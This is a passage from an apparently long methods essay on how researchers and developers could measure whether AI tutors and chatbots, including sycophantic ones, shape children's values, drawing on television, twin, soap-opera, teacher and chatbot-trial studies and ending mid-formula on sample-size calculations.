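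Across 406 samples since the 1970s, the average correlation between television viewing and such beliefs is 0.107. The correlation has stayed about the same even though television has changed enormously, and it is stronger for overall viewing than for viewing of particular genres. If AI influences children in a similar way, a child's total experience of AI could matter more than her experience of any one tutor.

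The average correlation doesn't establish that television changed anyone's mind, since people who already distrust strangers may stay in and watch more. Smaller samples also gave larger correlations, which can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished. But Gerbner's followers have good reason to think 0.107 could be too low, because nearly everyone watched some television and talked to people who watched more. Researchers could compare heavy viewers only with lighter ones, which leaves out any effect television had on both groups.

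### Genes, homes and shared values

Parents and children usually resemble each other only modestly in what they value, and more in religion than in most other things. A mother who prizes honesty may have an honest son because he copied her, because he inherited a cautious temperament that makes lying uncomfortable, or because he learned honesty at the church they both attend. Children can also influence their parents, as when a teenager persuades hers to worry about the climate.

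Most people in most places rank kindness above power, so a child's values will look a bit like any adult's, and some of the resemblance to her parents isn't specific to the family. Researchers can check for this by comparing a girl's ranking of Schwartz's ten values with her mother's and then with those of other children's mothers. If her ranking correlates at 0.60 with her mother's and at an average of 0.50 with the other mothers', only the difference of 0.10 is evidence of a resemblance specific to her family.

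The same check is essential in studies of AI. Suppose a girl's ranking correlates at 0.70 with her tutor's value profile and at 0.66 with the profile of a rival tutor she has never used. The 0.70 is then not strong evidence that her tutor passed on its values, because her ranking matches the rival's profile almost as closely. A panel study can also test whether the gap between the two correlations grows over the years.

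Twin studies separate genes from family background. Identical twins share all their genes, and fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If identical twins resemble each other more, the simplest explanation is genetic. Suppose identical twins' scores for valuing obedience correlate at 0.45 and fraternal twins' at 0.30. The standard estimates are then:

- genes: 2 × (0.45 − 0.30) = 30% of the variation
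- shared home and surroundings: 2 × 0.30 − 0.45 = 15%
- everything else, including random error: 1 − 0.45 = 55%

The method assumes that parents and others don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect their values. If they do, the method overstates the role of genes. It also assumes that people don't choose partners with similar values. They often do, which makes fraternal twins more alike genetically and leads researchers to overestimate the effect of the home.

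Twin studies typically attribute about a third to a half of the variation in adults' values and social attitudes to genes, and most of the rest to experiences that twins don't share. The shared home usually explains little of the variation among adults, but more among adolescents who still live there. These figures describe differences between people in a particular place and time, so they don't limit how much a new influence could change everyone. If every child in a country had the same flattering tutor, the tutor could change the average child's values a great deal without contributing to the differences that twin studies measure.

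Adoption studies compare children with their adoptive parents, who pass on no genes to them, so any resemblance has to come from living together or from the way agencies match children with families. But adoptive families tend to be more alike than families in general, which makes the home's influence harder to detect.

Genes complicate research on AI's effects on children because they can influence both how much a child uses AI and the outcome being measured. An anxious father may pass on a tendency to worry and also buy the tutor because he worries. A developer is unlikely to recruit thousands of twins, but it could compare ordinary siblings. Suppose children who use the tutor heavily score 0.30 standard deviations lower than other children on willingness to show their mistakes, but only 0.10 lower than their own siblings who use it less. Much of the 0.30 gap then probably came from differences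 between families.

Sibling comparisons have limits too. Siblings differ in about half of the genes that vary between people, and there is usually a reason one uses the tutor more. The lighter user may also overhear the tutor or borrow the account. Errors in the exposure log distort the comparison more, because siblings' true exposure is often similar and the errors make up a larger share of the difference between them. The figure of 0.10 could therefore be too high or too low. The comparison is still useful, because a developer that found no gap between siblings would have much less reason to suspect the tutor.

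### Panels of young people who use AI

*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*, a 2026 review, calls long-term evidence on adolescents "especially limited". It describes a cross-lagged study from China, *AI Technology panic* (Huang, Lai and colleagues, 2024), which surveyed 3,843 adolescents, aged 13 on average, in the spring and autumn of 2022. The researchers measured depression, anxiety and dependence on AI, which they defined as excessive use with signs of addiction.

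| Earlier measure | Later measure | Cross-lagged effect |
|---|---|---|
| Depression | AI dependence | 0.104 |
| Anxiety | AI dependence | 0.078 |
| AI dependence | Depression | 0.018 (not significant) |
| AI dependence | Anxiety | 0.018 (not significant) |

Huang and colleagues conclude that unhappy adolescents turn to AI, that dependence on AI doesn't make them unhappy, and that panic about it is unnecessary. The first conclusion is plausible, and they found some support for an explanation, since depressed adolescents became more likely to use AI to escape problems or avoid being alone. But they surveyed the adolescents only twice, too few times to fit the random-intercept model. As in the example of praise and self-doubt, a lasting trait such as loneliness could produce the apparent effect of depression on dependence.

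The evidence that AI does no harm is weaker still. The estimate of 0.018 is compatible with anything from about −0.01 to 0.045, and by a benchmark that Huang and colleagues use, 0.03 is a small effect. The surveys were only about half a year apart, and the first took place months before ChatGPT opened to the public, although the questionnaire printed in the paper gives ChatGPT as an example of AI. Most of these adolescents must have been thinking of voice assistants such as Siri, which couldn't hold the kind of conversation that worries people now.

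The paper also reports that the share of adolescents dependent on AI rose from 17% to 24%, but its threshold for dependence was low. Adolescents rated five statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), and anyone who averaged more than 2 counted as dependent. Someone who rated four statements 2 and the other 3 would average 2.2 and be included. One statement was "I feel anxious and upset when I cannot use artificial intelligence", which an anxious adolescent might agree with partly because of their anxiety.

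About a quarter of the original 5,057 adolescents didn't take part in the second survey, and they differed slightly from the rest in depression and AI dependence. This matters little in a six-month study but could matter more over several years, especially if the families who drop out are those who gave up on the product.

Most of the newer panels follow university students, and they measure different things. *Pathways linking AI dependence to psychological distress* treats dependence as relying on AI for academic work, which is different from feeling upset without it. *Perceived artificial intelligence dependence and anxiety symptoms among university students* warns against treating frequent use as dependence, because a student can use AI often and well. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-centred use of generative AI and later academic functioning*, surveyed students three times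 and distinguished those who checked the AI's answers and did their own work from those who let the AI replace that work. That distinction would be useful in research on children, who could use the same tutor either to practise or to avoid practising.

None of these panels measured a broad set of values.

Studies of younger children are slowly beginning. Ofcom's *Children's Online Insights Panel* (2026) followed 18 British children aged 8 to 17 through diaries and interviews from March 2025 to February 2026. Their use of AI grew noticeably over the year. The panel can't estimate effects because it included so few children, all chosen for being active online. But it could help researchers decide what to ask a larger group.

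UKRI, Britain's public research funder, has announced a far larger study, Generation New Era, of 30,000 children born in 2026. It is the first UK-wide study of its kind in 25 years, and the University of Cambridge is helping to lead it. It will collect data on these children long before most of them talk to a chatbot, which no study of today's ten-year-olds can do. But the children won't turn seven until 2033 or ten until 2036.

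In the United States, the American Institutes for Research plans to follow children and their families for a century. *The AI Century Study* describes repeated surveys and interviews, linked to school, work and health records. The institute says the study will observe patterns and won't alter anyone's exposure to AI, so it will face all the problems of interpretation described above. Both studies would be far more useful for research on values if they recorded what AI products said to the children as well as how long the children used them.

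Companies can collect data faster. OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) describes a system that follows each learner's chats over time and scores qualities such as persistence and self-direction. OpenAI is testing it with the University of Tartu and Stanford University on nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18, partly through a randomised trial. The system also includes standard tests of abilities such as critical thinking and memory, and can take in exam scores and classroom observations.

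Scores from chats can be collected cheaply and often, which would suit a random-intercept model. But they measure only how persistent a student is with ChatGPT, and a student who keeps trying there may still give up on a difficult book. The Child Mind Institute will need to solve the same problem as it develops ways to measure young people's mental health during chatbot use and over time, with support from the OpenAI Foundation.

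### When the AI changes during the study

An AI product can change completely or disappear during a long study, whereas a panel study of parenting can assume that a child has roughly the same mother throughout. Blake, Carter and Velloso (2026), in *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation*, list several cases. The maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, abruptly discontinued it. After an update to the companion app Replika, users said that their companions had had a "lobotomy". Character.AI decided to bar under-18s from open-ended conversations with its characters, starting on 25 November 2025. A four-year study of teenagers on Character.AI that began in 2024 would have lost the exposure in its second year.

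Smaller changes, such as an update that halves a tutor's flattery, are harder to notice. Researchers should log the version behind each reply and test every new version on the same set of children's messages. They can then analyze data from several versions together, because the versions differ in measurable qualities, such as how closely praise follows the quality of the work.

The random-intercept model could also miss a large effect that an update has on all the children at once. An update usually reaches all users at about the same time. If it makes the tutor more flattering to everyone, it raises the group mean, which the model subtracts before estimating effects, leaving only the differences in how much extra praise each child heard. To find the shared effect, researchers would have to compare these children with children who didn't get the update.

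The effects of age and of a new tutor version can also be hard to separate. If every child in a study is seven in 2027 and eight in 2028, and the tutor changes in between, researchers can't tell whether the children changed because they got older or because the tutor was different. Recruiting seven-, eight- and nine-year-olds together helps, because researchers can then compare eight-year-olds who used the old version with eight-year-olds who used the new one.

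### An AI that responds to the child

Because a tutor adapts to its user, a child's self-doubt may affect the tutor's praise as strongly as the praise affects the self-doubt. Both models allow for influence in each direction, but only from one survey to the next. A tutor can respond to "I'm so stupid" with a compliment within seconds. In yearly surveys, the self-doubt and the extra praise would rise together, and the data wouldn't show which came first.

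Weekly logs would help establish the order of events. Researchers can also measure exposure in a way that depends less on the child. They could record how strongly each version of the tutor praises the fixed set of test messages, then multiply that by the number of replies the child received. Fishing for compliments wouldn't raise this figure, although using the tutor more would.

Children sometimes design the AI characters they talk to. Blake and colleagues studied 4,172 members of Character.AI's official online community, half of whom were 13 to 17, and found that 59% had created their own characters. If a teenager writes a character who admires her and then comes to expect admiration, she has partly chosen what influenced her. Researchers could compare the character's first description with a questionnaire she answered before writing it, which would show how much the character reflected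 attitudes she already had.

### Heavy users and the missing comparison group

Most children use AI very little, and a few use it a lot. Tracking software on the devices of 6,488 Americans aged 4 to 17 showed that users spent an average of 2.4 minutes a day on generative AI apps. The median was about 11 seconds, while the heaviest users spent more than 40 minutes.

A few children use AI far more than the rest, which causes trouble for any model that fits a straight line. A child's influence on the slope grows with the square of her distance from the average, so one who uses AI for 40 minutes a day has about 300 times the influence of one at the median. The result would depend mostly on a handful of unusual children. Blake and colleagues found that the most engaged members of Character.AI's community were mostly girls or non-binary, and that many used it to manage their feelings. Researchers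 should deliberately recruit extra heavy users and compare them with one another. For example, they could compare children who all use AI for about 40 minutes a day but hear very different amounts of praise.

Children who don't use AI at all are becoming rare. The Estonian Ministry of Education and Research's *Estonia Announces A Groundbreaking National Initiative* set out a plan to bring AI tools to 20,000 students in September 2025 and another 38,000 a year later. Apolitical's *AI Leap* reports that teachers and students can decide how much to use the programme's app. Differences in use will therefore remain, but soon nearly all Estonian students will have had access. A family that keeps its children away from AI will probably differ from its neighbours in other ways, including in its values, and its children will have classmates and teachers who use AI.

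Researchers will then have to compare more exposure with less, as Gerbner's followers did with television. They can still learn a good deal by comparing children whose AIs behave differently, since a child with a blunt tutor is a better comparison for the girl than a child with no tutor. But they won't be able to go back and measure children from before AI was everywhere, so it is urgent to give the picture survey and similar measures to large groups of young children now, even where nobody has decided which AI product to study.

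## Experiments and natural experiments

Panel studies have to work around the lack of random assignment, both in which children use an AI and in how it talks to them. In an experiment, researchers assign both at random, so anxious parents can't steer their children towards an AI tutor, and children who crave approval are no more likely than others to get a version that flatters them.

### What random assignment adds

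In the invented example of 200 children, the six-point gap in confidence arose only because 80 of the 100 tutor users were anxious beforehand, against 20 of the 100 non-users. If researchers had assigned the tutor to half of the same children at random, each group would have had about 50 anxious children. In about 95% of such draws, the tutor group would have had between 43 and 57 anxious children. A split of 57 to 43 would create a gap of only 1.4 points.

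Unlike statistical adjustment, a lottery also tends to balance things nobody measured, such as how parents react to a bad mark. Some imbalance always remains, but it shrinks as the groups get larger, and significance tests allow for it.

The benefit of random assignment lasts only if researchers keep comparing the original groups. If children who dislike a blunt tutor quit and are dropped from the analysis, the blunt group will consist of children who tolerate bluntness unusually well. Researchers therefore count every child in her original group, even if she stopped using the tutor after a week, and try to test the children who quit.

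### Chatbot trials with adults

The largest trial of this kind came from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, asked 981 people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined three modes (text, neutral voice or engaging voice) with three types of conversation topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). The main outcomes were loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use of it.

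The differences between the groups were tiny. For example, the two voices' estimated effects on self-rated emotional dependence differed by about 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who talked longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent, but the researchers hadn't assigned how long anyone talked, so this is only a correlation. Loneliness fell slightly across the whole trial, but without a group that used no chatbot, Fang and colleagues couldn't tell whether the chatbot or something else, such as the season, was responsible.

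Their main analysis adjusts for minutes of use, which weakens the randomisation. Average use was 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Comparing people who each spent six minutes a day therefore means comparing typical users of the engaging voice with text users who were keener than most of their group. A developer could easily make the same mistake when studying a tutor whose warm praise keeps children using it longer.

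The trial is still a useful model because the researchers changed the voices' manner mainly by giving the chatbot different written instructions. A developer could vary a tutor's praise in the same way at almost no cost.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with the companion app Replika or playing word games such as Wordle. Among the 155 who finished, the two groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or reported effects on their relationships. The Replika group had a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but not after three. Among those who answered a follow-up survey four weeks after the trial, 62% of the word-game players said they had kept playing, while only 22% of the Replika users said they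 had kept chatting.

A trial with fewer than 80 people in each group will miss a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations about half the time, so these results rule out only fairly large effects. Guingrich and Graziano also found that people who attributed more human qualities to Replika reported a bigger effect on their social lives. But they hadn't assigned anyone to see it as human, and people who give high ratings on one question may also do so on the other. The surveys included Rosenberg's self-esteem scale, but self-esteem was not among the main outcomes.

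Sycophancy had a much clearer effect in two experiments reported in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In the first, 804 people read about a conflict in which most readers of an online forum thought the narrator was in the wrong. They then read an AI reply that either took the narrator's side or agreed with the forum. In the second, 800 people spent eight rounds discussing a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that the researchers had made either sycophantic or non-sycophantic.

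| Difference made by the sycophantic AI (scale of 1 to 7) | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the conflict, for example by apologising | −1.45 (28% lower) | −0.49 (10% lower) |

People also trusted the sycophantic AI more and rated its answers about 9% higher in quality. They may have become less willing to apologise because the sycophantic AI mentioned the other person less often.

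These are effects on people's stated intentions moments after the conversation. In the first experiment, the comparison reply told people that the narrator was wrong, so honest criticism may explain as much of the gap as flattery does. The experiment therefore can't show how flattery compares with no advice, though this doesn't matter to a developer choosing between the two styles. Still, Cheng and colleagues have shown that an AI's habit of taking sides can affect people's readiness to make amends, which is close to a value, without the AI lecturing them about it.

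The participants in all three trials were adults. In the OpenAI–MIT trial they were 40 on average, and by that age most people have had decades to settle what they think of themselves. A child might change more, or might ignore an adviser that an adult would take seriously. Children also have less control over what happens next. A seven-year-old whose chatbot says she was right to shout at her brother may still have to apologise because her mother insists. We therefore can't use the trials to estimate the size of the effect on children, or even to reliably predict its direction. But they show that researchers can assign an AI's manner at random and detect a difference.

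### Did the moral ratings really stay shifted?

The participants in the experiment by Teng and colleagues were also adults. A chatbot shifted their moral ratings, and the shift seemed to last two weeks. The chatbot argued for a lower rating when a person's rating was above 5 on the nine-point scale and for a higher one when it was below 5. Ratings tend to move in those directions even without a chatbot because of regression to the mean, in which extreme scores are usually followed by more average ones.

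The paper's main comparison doesn't rule out regression to the mean. In the control condition, people chatted about neutral topics, such as whether they preferred cats or dogs, and their average rating of the control scenarios hardly changed. But that average started at 5.58, close to the middle, so falls in the high ratings and rises in the low ones would largely have cancelled out. The paper's "persuasion index" has a similar flaw. For the scenarios that people discussed, it counts movement in the chatbot's direction, which was nearly always towards the middle, as positive. For the control scenarios, it counts rises as positive and falls as negative. Regression therefore raises the score for the discussed scenarios but not for the control scenarios.

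In a supplementary analysis, Teng and colleagues split the control ratings at 5 and compared like with like. For ratings that started high, they found this:

| Period | Chatbot argued for leniency | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Before the chat to just after it | Fell | No significant change |
| Just after the chat to two weeks later | No significant change | Fell |

The first row is good evidence that the chatbot changed people's ratings on the day. The second row is harder to interpret. Teng and colleagues take it as a sign that persuasion lasted, because the persuaded ratings stayed down while the control ratings regressed. But if high ratings fall within two weeks without any persuasion, some of the persuaded ratings would have been lower by then anyway. The gap between the two groups also narrowed. Comparing the groups' total falls from the first rating to the last would settle the matter,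 but the paper doesn't report that comparison for the split controls.

Regression to the mean may have been absent on the day because people remembered the rating they had given a few minutes earlier. They probably no longer remembered it two weeks later. If ratings made two weeks apart correlated at 0.75, high ratings that averaged 7.48 would fall to about 5.58 + 0.75 × (7.48 − 5.58), or 7.0, without any persuasion. The actual average was 6.81, so on that assumption regression would account for about 0.5 of the 0.7-point fall.

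It would explain less of the rise in low ratings, from 3.19 to 4.67, since the same calculation predicts a rise to only about 3.8. However, that analysis included only 26 people. The claim that the shift lasted two weeks is therefore plausible for the low ratings but doubtful for the high ones.

The experiment would have avoided the problem if the chatbot had picked its direction at random for every rating, as it did when someone gave exactly 5. Regression would then have affected both directions equally. The control chats should also have covered the same scenarios, because five minutes of thinking about a judge who tries his friend's case could change a rating whatever the chatbot said.

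The chatbot's overall effect on how much punishment people wanted had disappeared after two weeks. People rated the same eight scenarios each time, so nobody knows whether they became more lenient about anything else. Even a lasting shift in these ratings would therefore not have shown a change in values as this reference defines them.

### When nobody can assign children for years

An ethics committee is unlikely to let researchers give half a group of seven-year-olds a flattering AI tutor for three years and forbid the other half to use AI. Even if one did, the second group might use it anyway. The makers of *Sesame Street* had a similar problem when the programme began in 1969. They hired the Educational Testing Service to evaluate the programme, and the researchers encouraged a random selection of disadvantaged children to watch. So many of the other children also watched that the comparison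 failed.

In the second year, the researchers went to two cities where many poor families couldn't receive the programme and gave randomly chosen families cable television or a converter for their set. The children in those families gained 0.36 standard deviations more on a vocabulary test than the other children. Critics pointed out that the researchers had also encouraged these families to watch, and that encouragement might have raised scores by itself.

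A natural experiment can cover far more children and many more years than an experiment. *Early Childhood Education by MOOC* (Kearney and Levine, 2016) uses the fact that only about two-thirds of Americans could receive *Sesame Street* in 1969. In many places the programme was broadcast on ultra-high frequency (UHF), whose signals didn't travel as far as those of the older channels, and only 54% of households with a television had a set that could receive UHF. Regulators had assigned the frequencies years earlier, for reasons unrelated to preschool children.

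Kearney and Levine used the 1980 census to compare how many young people were in the right school grade for their age in counties with strong and weak reception. Strong-reception counties might also have had better schools, so the study used a method called difference-in-differences. Children who had already started school by 1969 were too old to benefit much from the programme, so Kearney and Levine could use them to estimate how the two kinds of county differed without it. The percentages in this table are invented, but the gaps between the rows resemble those they found.

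| In the right grade for their age | Started school by 1968 | Started school in 1970 or later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong reception | 78.2% | 81.0% | +2.8 |
| Weak reception | 78.0% | 79.0% | +1.0 |
| Difference | 0.2 | 2.0 | **+1.8** |

Weak-reception counties improved by one point, perhaps because younger pupils had less time to fall behind. Strong-reception counties improved by 2.8, so the estimated effect of better reception is 2.8 − 1.0 = 1.8 points.

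This assumes that both kinds of county would have changed by the same amount without the programme. Nobody can check that directly, but it is more believable if the gap between them was steady beforehand. Kearney and Levine found no significant difference between the counties among older children, and the gap opened with the children who started school just after the programme began. They also adjusted for food stamps and the preschool scheme Head Start, two government programmes that were spreading at the time.

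Their fuller analysis gives a larger effect. A 30-percentage-point rise in the share of homes that could receive the programme put 3.2 more children in every hundred in the right grade. Since 20.3% of children were behind, this reduced the number behind by about 16%. The published version, *Early Childhood Education by Television* (Kearney and Levine, 2019), again reports better school performance, particularly for boys.

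The analysis measures the effect of being able to receive the programme, not of watching it. In the 28 cities with audience figures, coverage 30 percentage points higher went with viewing about 17 points higher among two- to five-year-olds. If the whole effect came through viewing, every 100 extra viewers would mean about 18 more children in the right grade. That is a surprisingly large effect, since only 20 in 100 children were behind without the programme. The audience figures may have missed occasional viewers, or the children whose viewing depended on reception may have had the most to gain. The estimate may also be too high.

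The census recorded where people lived in 1980, not in 1969, so Kearney and Levine included only people still living in the state where they were born and assumed that they had grown up near their current home. Mistakes about where people grew up usually make an effect look smaller. In the long term, better reception had no detectable effect on finishing high school, and its effects on work and wages were small and uncertain. Early changes in children's values could fade, as early changes in their abilities may.

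### Soap operas and family size

Brazilian soap operas are a closer parallel to implicit transmission than *Sesame Street*, which set out to teach letters and numbers. The soap operas never explicitly told viewers to have fewer children. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2008) examined 115 that the Globo network broadcast between 1965 and 1999. Among the leading female characters aged 50 or under, 72% had no children and 21% had one, partly because a plot about four or five families becomes unmanageable if the families are large. In 1970, by contrast, Brazilian women had an average of 5.8 children each.

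Globo's signal reached different parts of Brazil in different years, covering 4 of 3,659 areas in 1970, about 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. La Ferrara and colleagues could therefore compare births before and after the signal arrived with births over the same years in areas that did not yet have it. Coverage lowered a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year by 0.6 percentage points, from an average of about 9%. That is roughly the effect associated with two more years of schooling. The effect was largest in poorer and less educated households.

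Globo entered richer areas first, and families there were already smaller. The researchers accounted for lasting differences between areas and tracked births from ten years before Globo's arrival to ten years after it. They found that births started to fall only after the signal came. They also ran a placebo test and found that Globo's future arrival did not predict births in areas that didn't have it yet.

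It is harder to show that the soap operas, rather than television in general, were responsible. The arrival of SBT, a rival network that relied on imported programmes, had no significant effect on births. Parents in areas with Globo were also more likely to name babies after soap-opera characters. In 33% of those areas, at least one of the twenty most popular names matched a leading character from that year, compared with 8.5% of areas without Globo. La Ferrara and colleagues call this evidence suggestive, which seems right, since the name comparison included only 47 areas without Globo.

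The census recorded births, not attitudes. Women may have come to want smaller families, or they may have wanted them already and learned from television that other people lived that way. The study shows a change in a major life decision, and a change in values is one likely explanation. A developer with only behavioural records, such as how often children redo a wrong answer, would have the same difficulty telling whether values had changed.

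### Teachers who change conduct as well as test scores

An AI tutor is more like a teacher than a soap opera because it responds to each child's work. In *The Full Measure of a Teacher*, Jackson (2019) used records of about 574,000 ninth-graders (usually aged 14 or 15) in North Carolina to estimate what individual teachers change besides test scores. He combined absences, suspensions, grades and whether a student moved up a year on time into a "behavior index". He then predicted each student's results from earlier scores, earlier behaviour and family background. A teacher whose students regularly do better than predicted on test scores or behaviour has high value-added for that outcome.

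To see whether these effects last, Jackson rated each teacher using data from students in other years and looked at what share of the teacher's current students finished high school on time. Having a teacher one standard deviation better at improving behaviour raised that share by 1.46 percentage points, compared with 0.12 points for a teacher one standard deviation better at raising test scores.

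The two abilities overlapped little. Among the third of teachers who did most for behaviour, 58% were above average at raising test scores, compared with nearly 40% of the third who did least. If AI tutors are similar, a company that picks the version with the best maths results will learn very little about how that version affects children's conduct.

Nobody assigned students to teachers at random, so ambitious parents may have secured places with particular teachers in ways the records don't capture. The behaviour index also depends partly on the teachers, since generous marking raises grades and could help a student graduate without changing the student. Jackson warns that teachers could inflate grades or stop reporting misconduct if their pay depended on the index. An AI tutor that marks children's work would create the same problem, so researchers need measures that the tutor can't influence.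 Attendance and suspensions are also indirect measures of values, because a boy may turn up more often just because he likes the lessons.

### What the AI tutor trials measured

Researchers have begun to run large randomised trials of AI tutors in schools. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reported that eight weeks of teacher-led use of the Gemini tutor raised maths scores by 0.26 standard deviations, more than a typical year's progress there. Stronger pupils gained most. In 18 Tennessee middle schools, *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, August 2026) found only small gains from the learning site Khan Academy with an AI tutor. The gains were similar to those from Khan Academy alone, and pupils seldom used the AI.

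The main results of both trials concern learning, and better scores don't show whether pupils' motivation, self-concept or values changed. If pupils judge themselves against their classmates, the weaker ones in Sierra Leone could have learned more maths than before but come to think less of their own ability, because the stronger ones pulled further ahead.

Trials like these are a good opportunity to find out, since the hardest part, persuading schools to accept a lottery, is already done. The researchers would need to give pupils in both groups the picture survey, a self-esteem scale and a task on hiding mistakes before the tutor arrives and again at the end. They should use testers who don't know which schools have the tutor. They would also need permission to keep records of the tutor's praise and corrections, because otherwise they could detect a change but not know what in the tutor's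 behaviour had caused it. Repeating the tests a year later would show whether any change lasted.

Eight weeks is probably too short for values to change, and the effects may be smaller than those on maths, so such a trial might need many more schools. Low use makes effects even harder to detect. If only a quarter of pupils use a tutor, and it lowers their willingness to show mistakes by 0.20 standard deviations, the average for everyone offered the tutor falls by 0.05. A result near zero in Tennessee would therefore have been weak evidence about children who talk to an AI every day.

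### Assigning praise styles at random

A developer can run an experiment by giving every child the tutor and randomly assigning how it talks, so no child has to go without AI. In the simplest version, half the children get the current style and half get praise that matches the quality of their work. Making the tutor more flattering than it already is would be hard to justify, but there is no reason to expect that testing a less flattering version would put any child at extra risk.

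The developer can test a second habit at the same time, without recruiting more children, by randomly dividing 400 children into four equal groups.

| | Current praise | Praise that matches the work |
|---|---|---|
| Tutor corrects its own slips silently | 100 children | 100 children |
| Tutor points out its own slips | 100 children | 100 children |

The developer compares the two columns to find the effect of praise, and the two rows to find the effect of admitting slips. Each column and each row has 200 children. The design is weaker at showing whether the two habits work differently in combination, since each combination has only 100 children.

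A lottery also solves a problem in the panel studies. A child who doubts herself may still draw extra praise from either version, so researchers should compare the groups as assigned, not by how much praise each child heard. They should use the logs only to check that the two styles differed. If the slope of praise against quality was meant to be 0.1 in one group and 0.7 in the other but was actually 0.3 and 0.4, researchers could learn little about praise from a finding of no effect. Any update to the underlying model could narrow the gap this way, so the developer should repeat the check after each one.

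Classmates may compare what the tutor tells them, and a child with the plainer version could then feel slighted, which she wouldn't if everyone had it. Assigning the same version to a whole class avoids this but requires more children, because pupils in the same class tend to resemble one another.

After a year or two, the developer could move all the children to the same style and test them again several months later. If the children who used to hear constant praise still hide more of their mistakes, the effect has outlasted the praise. If the groups have converged, the praise probably affected behaviour only while it continued. The experiment compares two styles of tutor, so it can't measure an effect they share, such as the effect of always having a patient helper.

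### Releasing a tutor in stages

To find a shared effect, researchers need some children who don't have the tutor yet. Companies often can't supply every school at once, and a school that has to wait anyway loses nothing if a lottery decides the order. With 60 schools, the release might look like this:

| | First year | Second year | Third year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A (20 schools) | Tutor | Tutor | Tutor |
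| Group B (20 schools) | No tutor | Tutor | Tutor |
| Group C (20 schools) | No tutor | No tutor | Tutor |

In the first year, researchers compare group A with B and C. At the end of the second year, comparing A with C gives the effect of two years' use, and comparing B with C gives the effect of one. By the third year every school has the tutor, so researchers can't measure the effect of three years' use. To make that possible, the developer would have to make group C wait longer, which schools may resist if the tutor improves maths results.

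Researchers should not use schools that already have the tutor as the comparison for schools that have just received it. Suppose each year with the tutor lowers children's willingness to show mistakes by 0.1 standard deviations. During the second year, willingness will fall by 0.1 both in schools that received the tutor in the first year and in schools that received it in the second, so comparing the two changes would suggest that the tutor has no effect. Some standard methods for analysing staggered releases make this comparison automatically, so the analyst has to exclude it.

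Schools that start later will probably get a newer version of the tutor. If group B changes less in its first year than group A did, the cause could be an update rather than a difference between the children, so researchers again need to test each version on the same messages. Children in the waiting schools will also use other chatbots at home, just as children in the first *Sesame Street* trial watched the show without being encouraged to. The comparison then measures the effect of adding this tutor to the AI that children already use.

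If a company chose the order of schools itself, perhaps starting with those that pay most, researchers can still use difference-in-differences and the checks that La Ferrara and colleagues applied to Globo. The results will be less certain than with a lottery, because the schools that came first may have been changing in other ways.

Age limits create another kind of natural experiment. When Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025, users a few months short of 18 lost access while users a few months older, who were otherwise very similar, kept it. Researchers who had already been surveying both groups could have compared how their self-esteem changed over the following weeks. They would have had to allow for teenagers who lied about their age, and the comparison would soon have ended as the younger group turned 18. They would also have learned little about seven-year-olds.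 A company that plans to change its age limit, or to make its tutor less flattering in one country before another, can give researchers a few months' notice so they can measure children beforehand.

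## What a developer could do

A developer has to decide how an AI tutor should talk to today's seven-year-olds before they grow up. It can start with checks that take days and involve no children, and save the slow, expensive work for the questions those checks don't answer. This table sets out a programme for a maths tutor. The thresholds are invented, and a real developer would have to justify its own.

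| When | What the developer does | Result that triggers a change |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Profiles the values and praise in the tutor's replies | Slope of praise against quality below 0.5, or intercept above 1.0 |
| At every update | Repeats the profile on the same test messages | Slope moves by more than 0.2, or intercept by more than 0.4 |
| Every few months | Compares how the tutor treats different groups of children | Equally good work gets praise that differs by more than 0.3 points |
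| First two years | Randomly assigns praise styles among families who agree | One style leaves children 0.10 standard deviations less willing to show mistakes |
| Every year after that | Tests the same children again, including those who stopped | The difference persists or grows |

### From the first profile to a long study

The first profile has to cover the finished product, including the company's written instructions. The developer sends the tutor a few hundred messages of the kind children write, such as wrong answers, half-finished sums and "I'm so stupid", and codes the replies. The developer can then simulate a month of use to see whether the tutor becomes more flattering as it gets to know a child. The girl's tutor, with a slope of 0.1 and an intercept of 3.0, would have failed these tests before she used it, and new instructions might have fixed it.

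Each threshold should be wider than the test's own error. If replies scatter by about 0.8 points around the line, 200 replies spread evenly over five levels of quality are enough to estimate the slope to within about 0.08. A change of 0.2 between versions is then unlikely to be due to chance. The estimate of the intercept is less precise, so the intercept needs a wider threshold. The developer should also keep some test messages from the engineers who tune the tutor, because tuning it on all of them could raise its score without improving how it treats children.

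To compare groups of children, the developer can submit the same piece of work with different descriptions of the child, as Tan and colleagues did with essays. It should then check whether the same differences in the replies appear in real conversations, where children's own messages also affect the replies. Some differences are reasonable, since a six-year-old needs shorter explanations than a twelve-year-old. But if children who call themselves stupid get stronger praise for equally good work, they learn less about how they are doing from the praise.

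Only versions that pass these checks should enter a trial. The developer might compare praise that matches the work with feedback that describes the work with almost no praise. Nobody knows which is better for a seven-year-old over two years, so no family gets a version that the developer believes is worse. The yearly tests continue after the trial ends, making it a panel study whose groups were comparable at the start.

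The developer should write down all the triggers before the first profile and publish them with a date. A team that has spent two years on a version can easily find reasons why a bad result doesn't count.

### How many children the trial needs

Even a well-run trial can miss a real effect by chance. Researchers usually accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For two equal groups, the number of children needed is:

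children per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / *d*²

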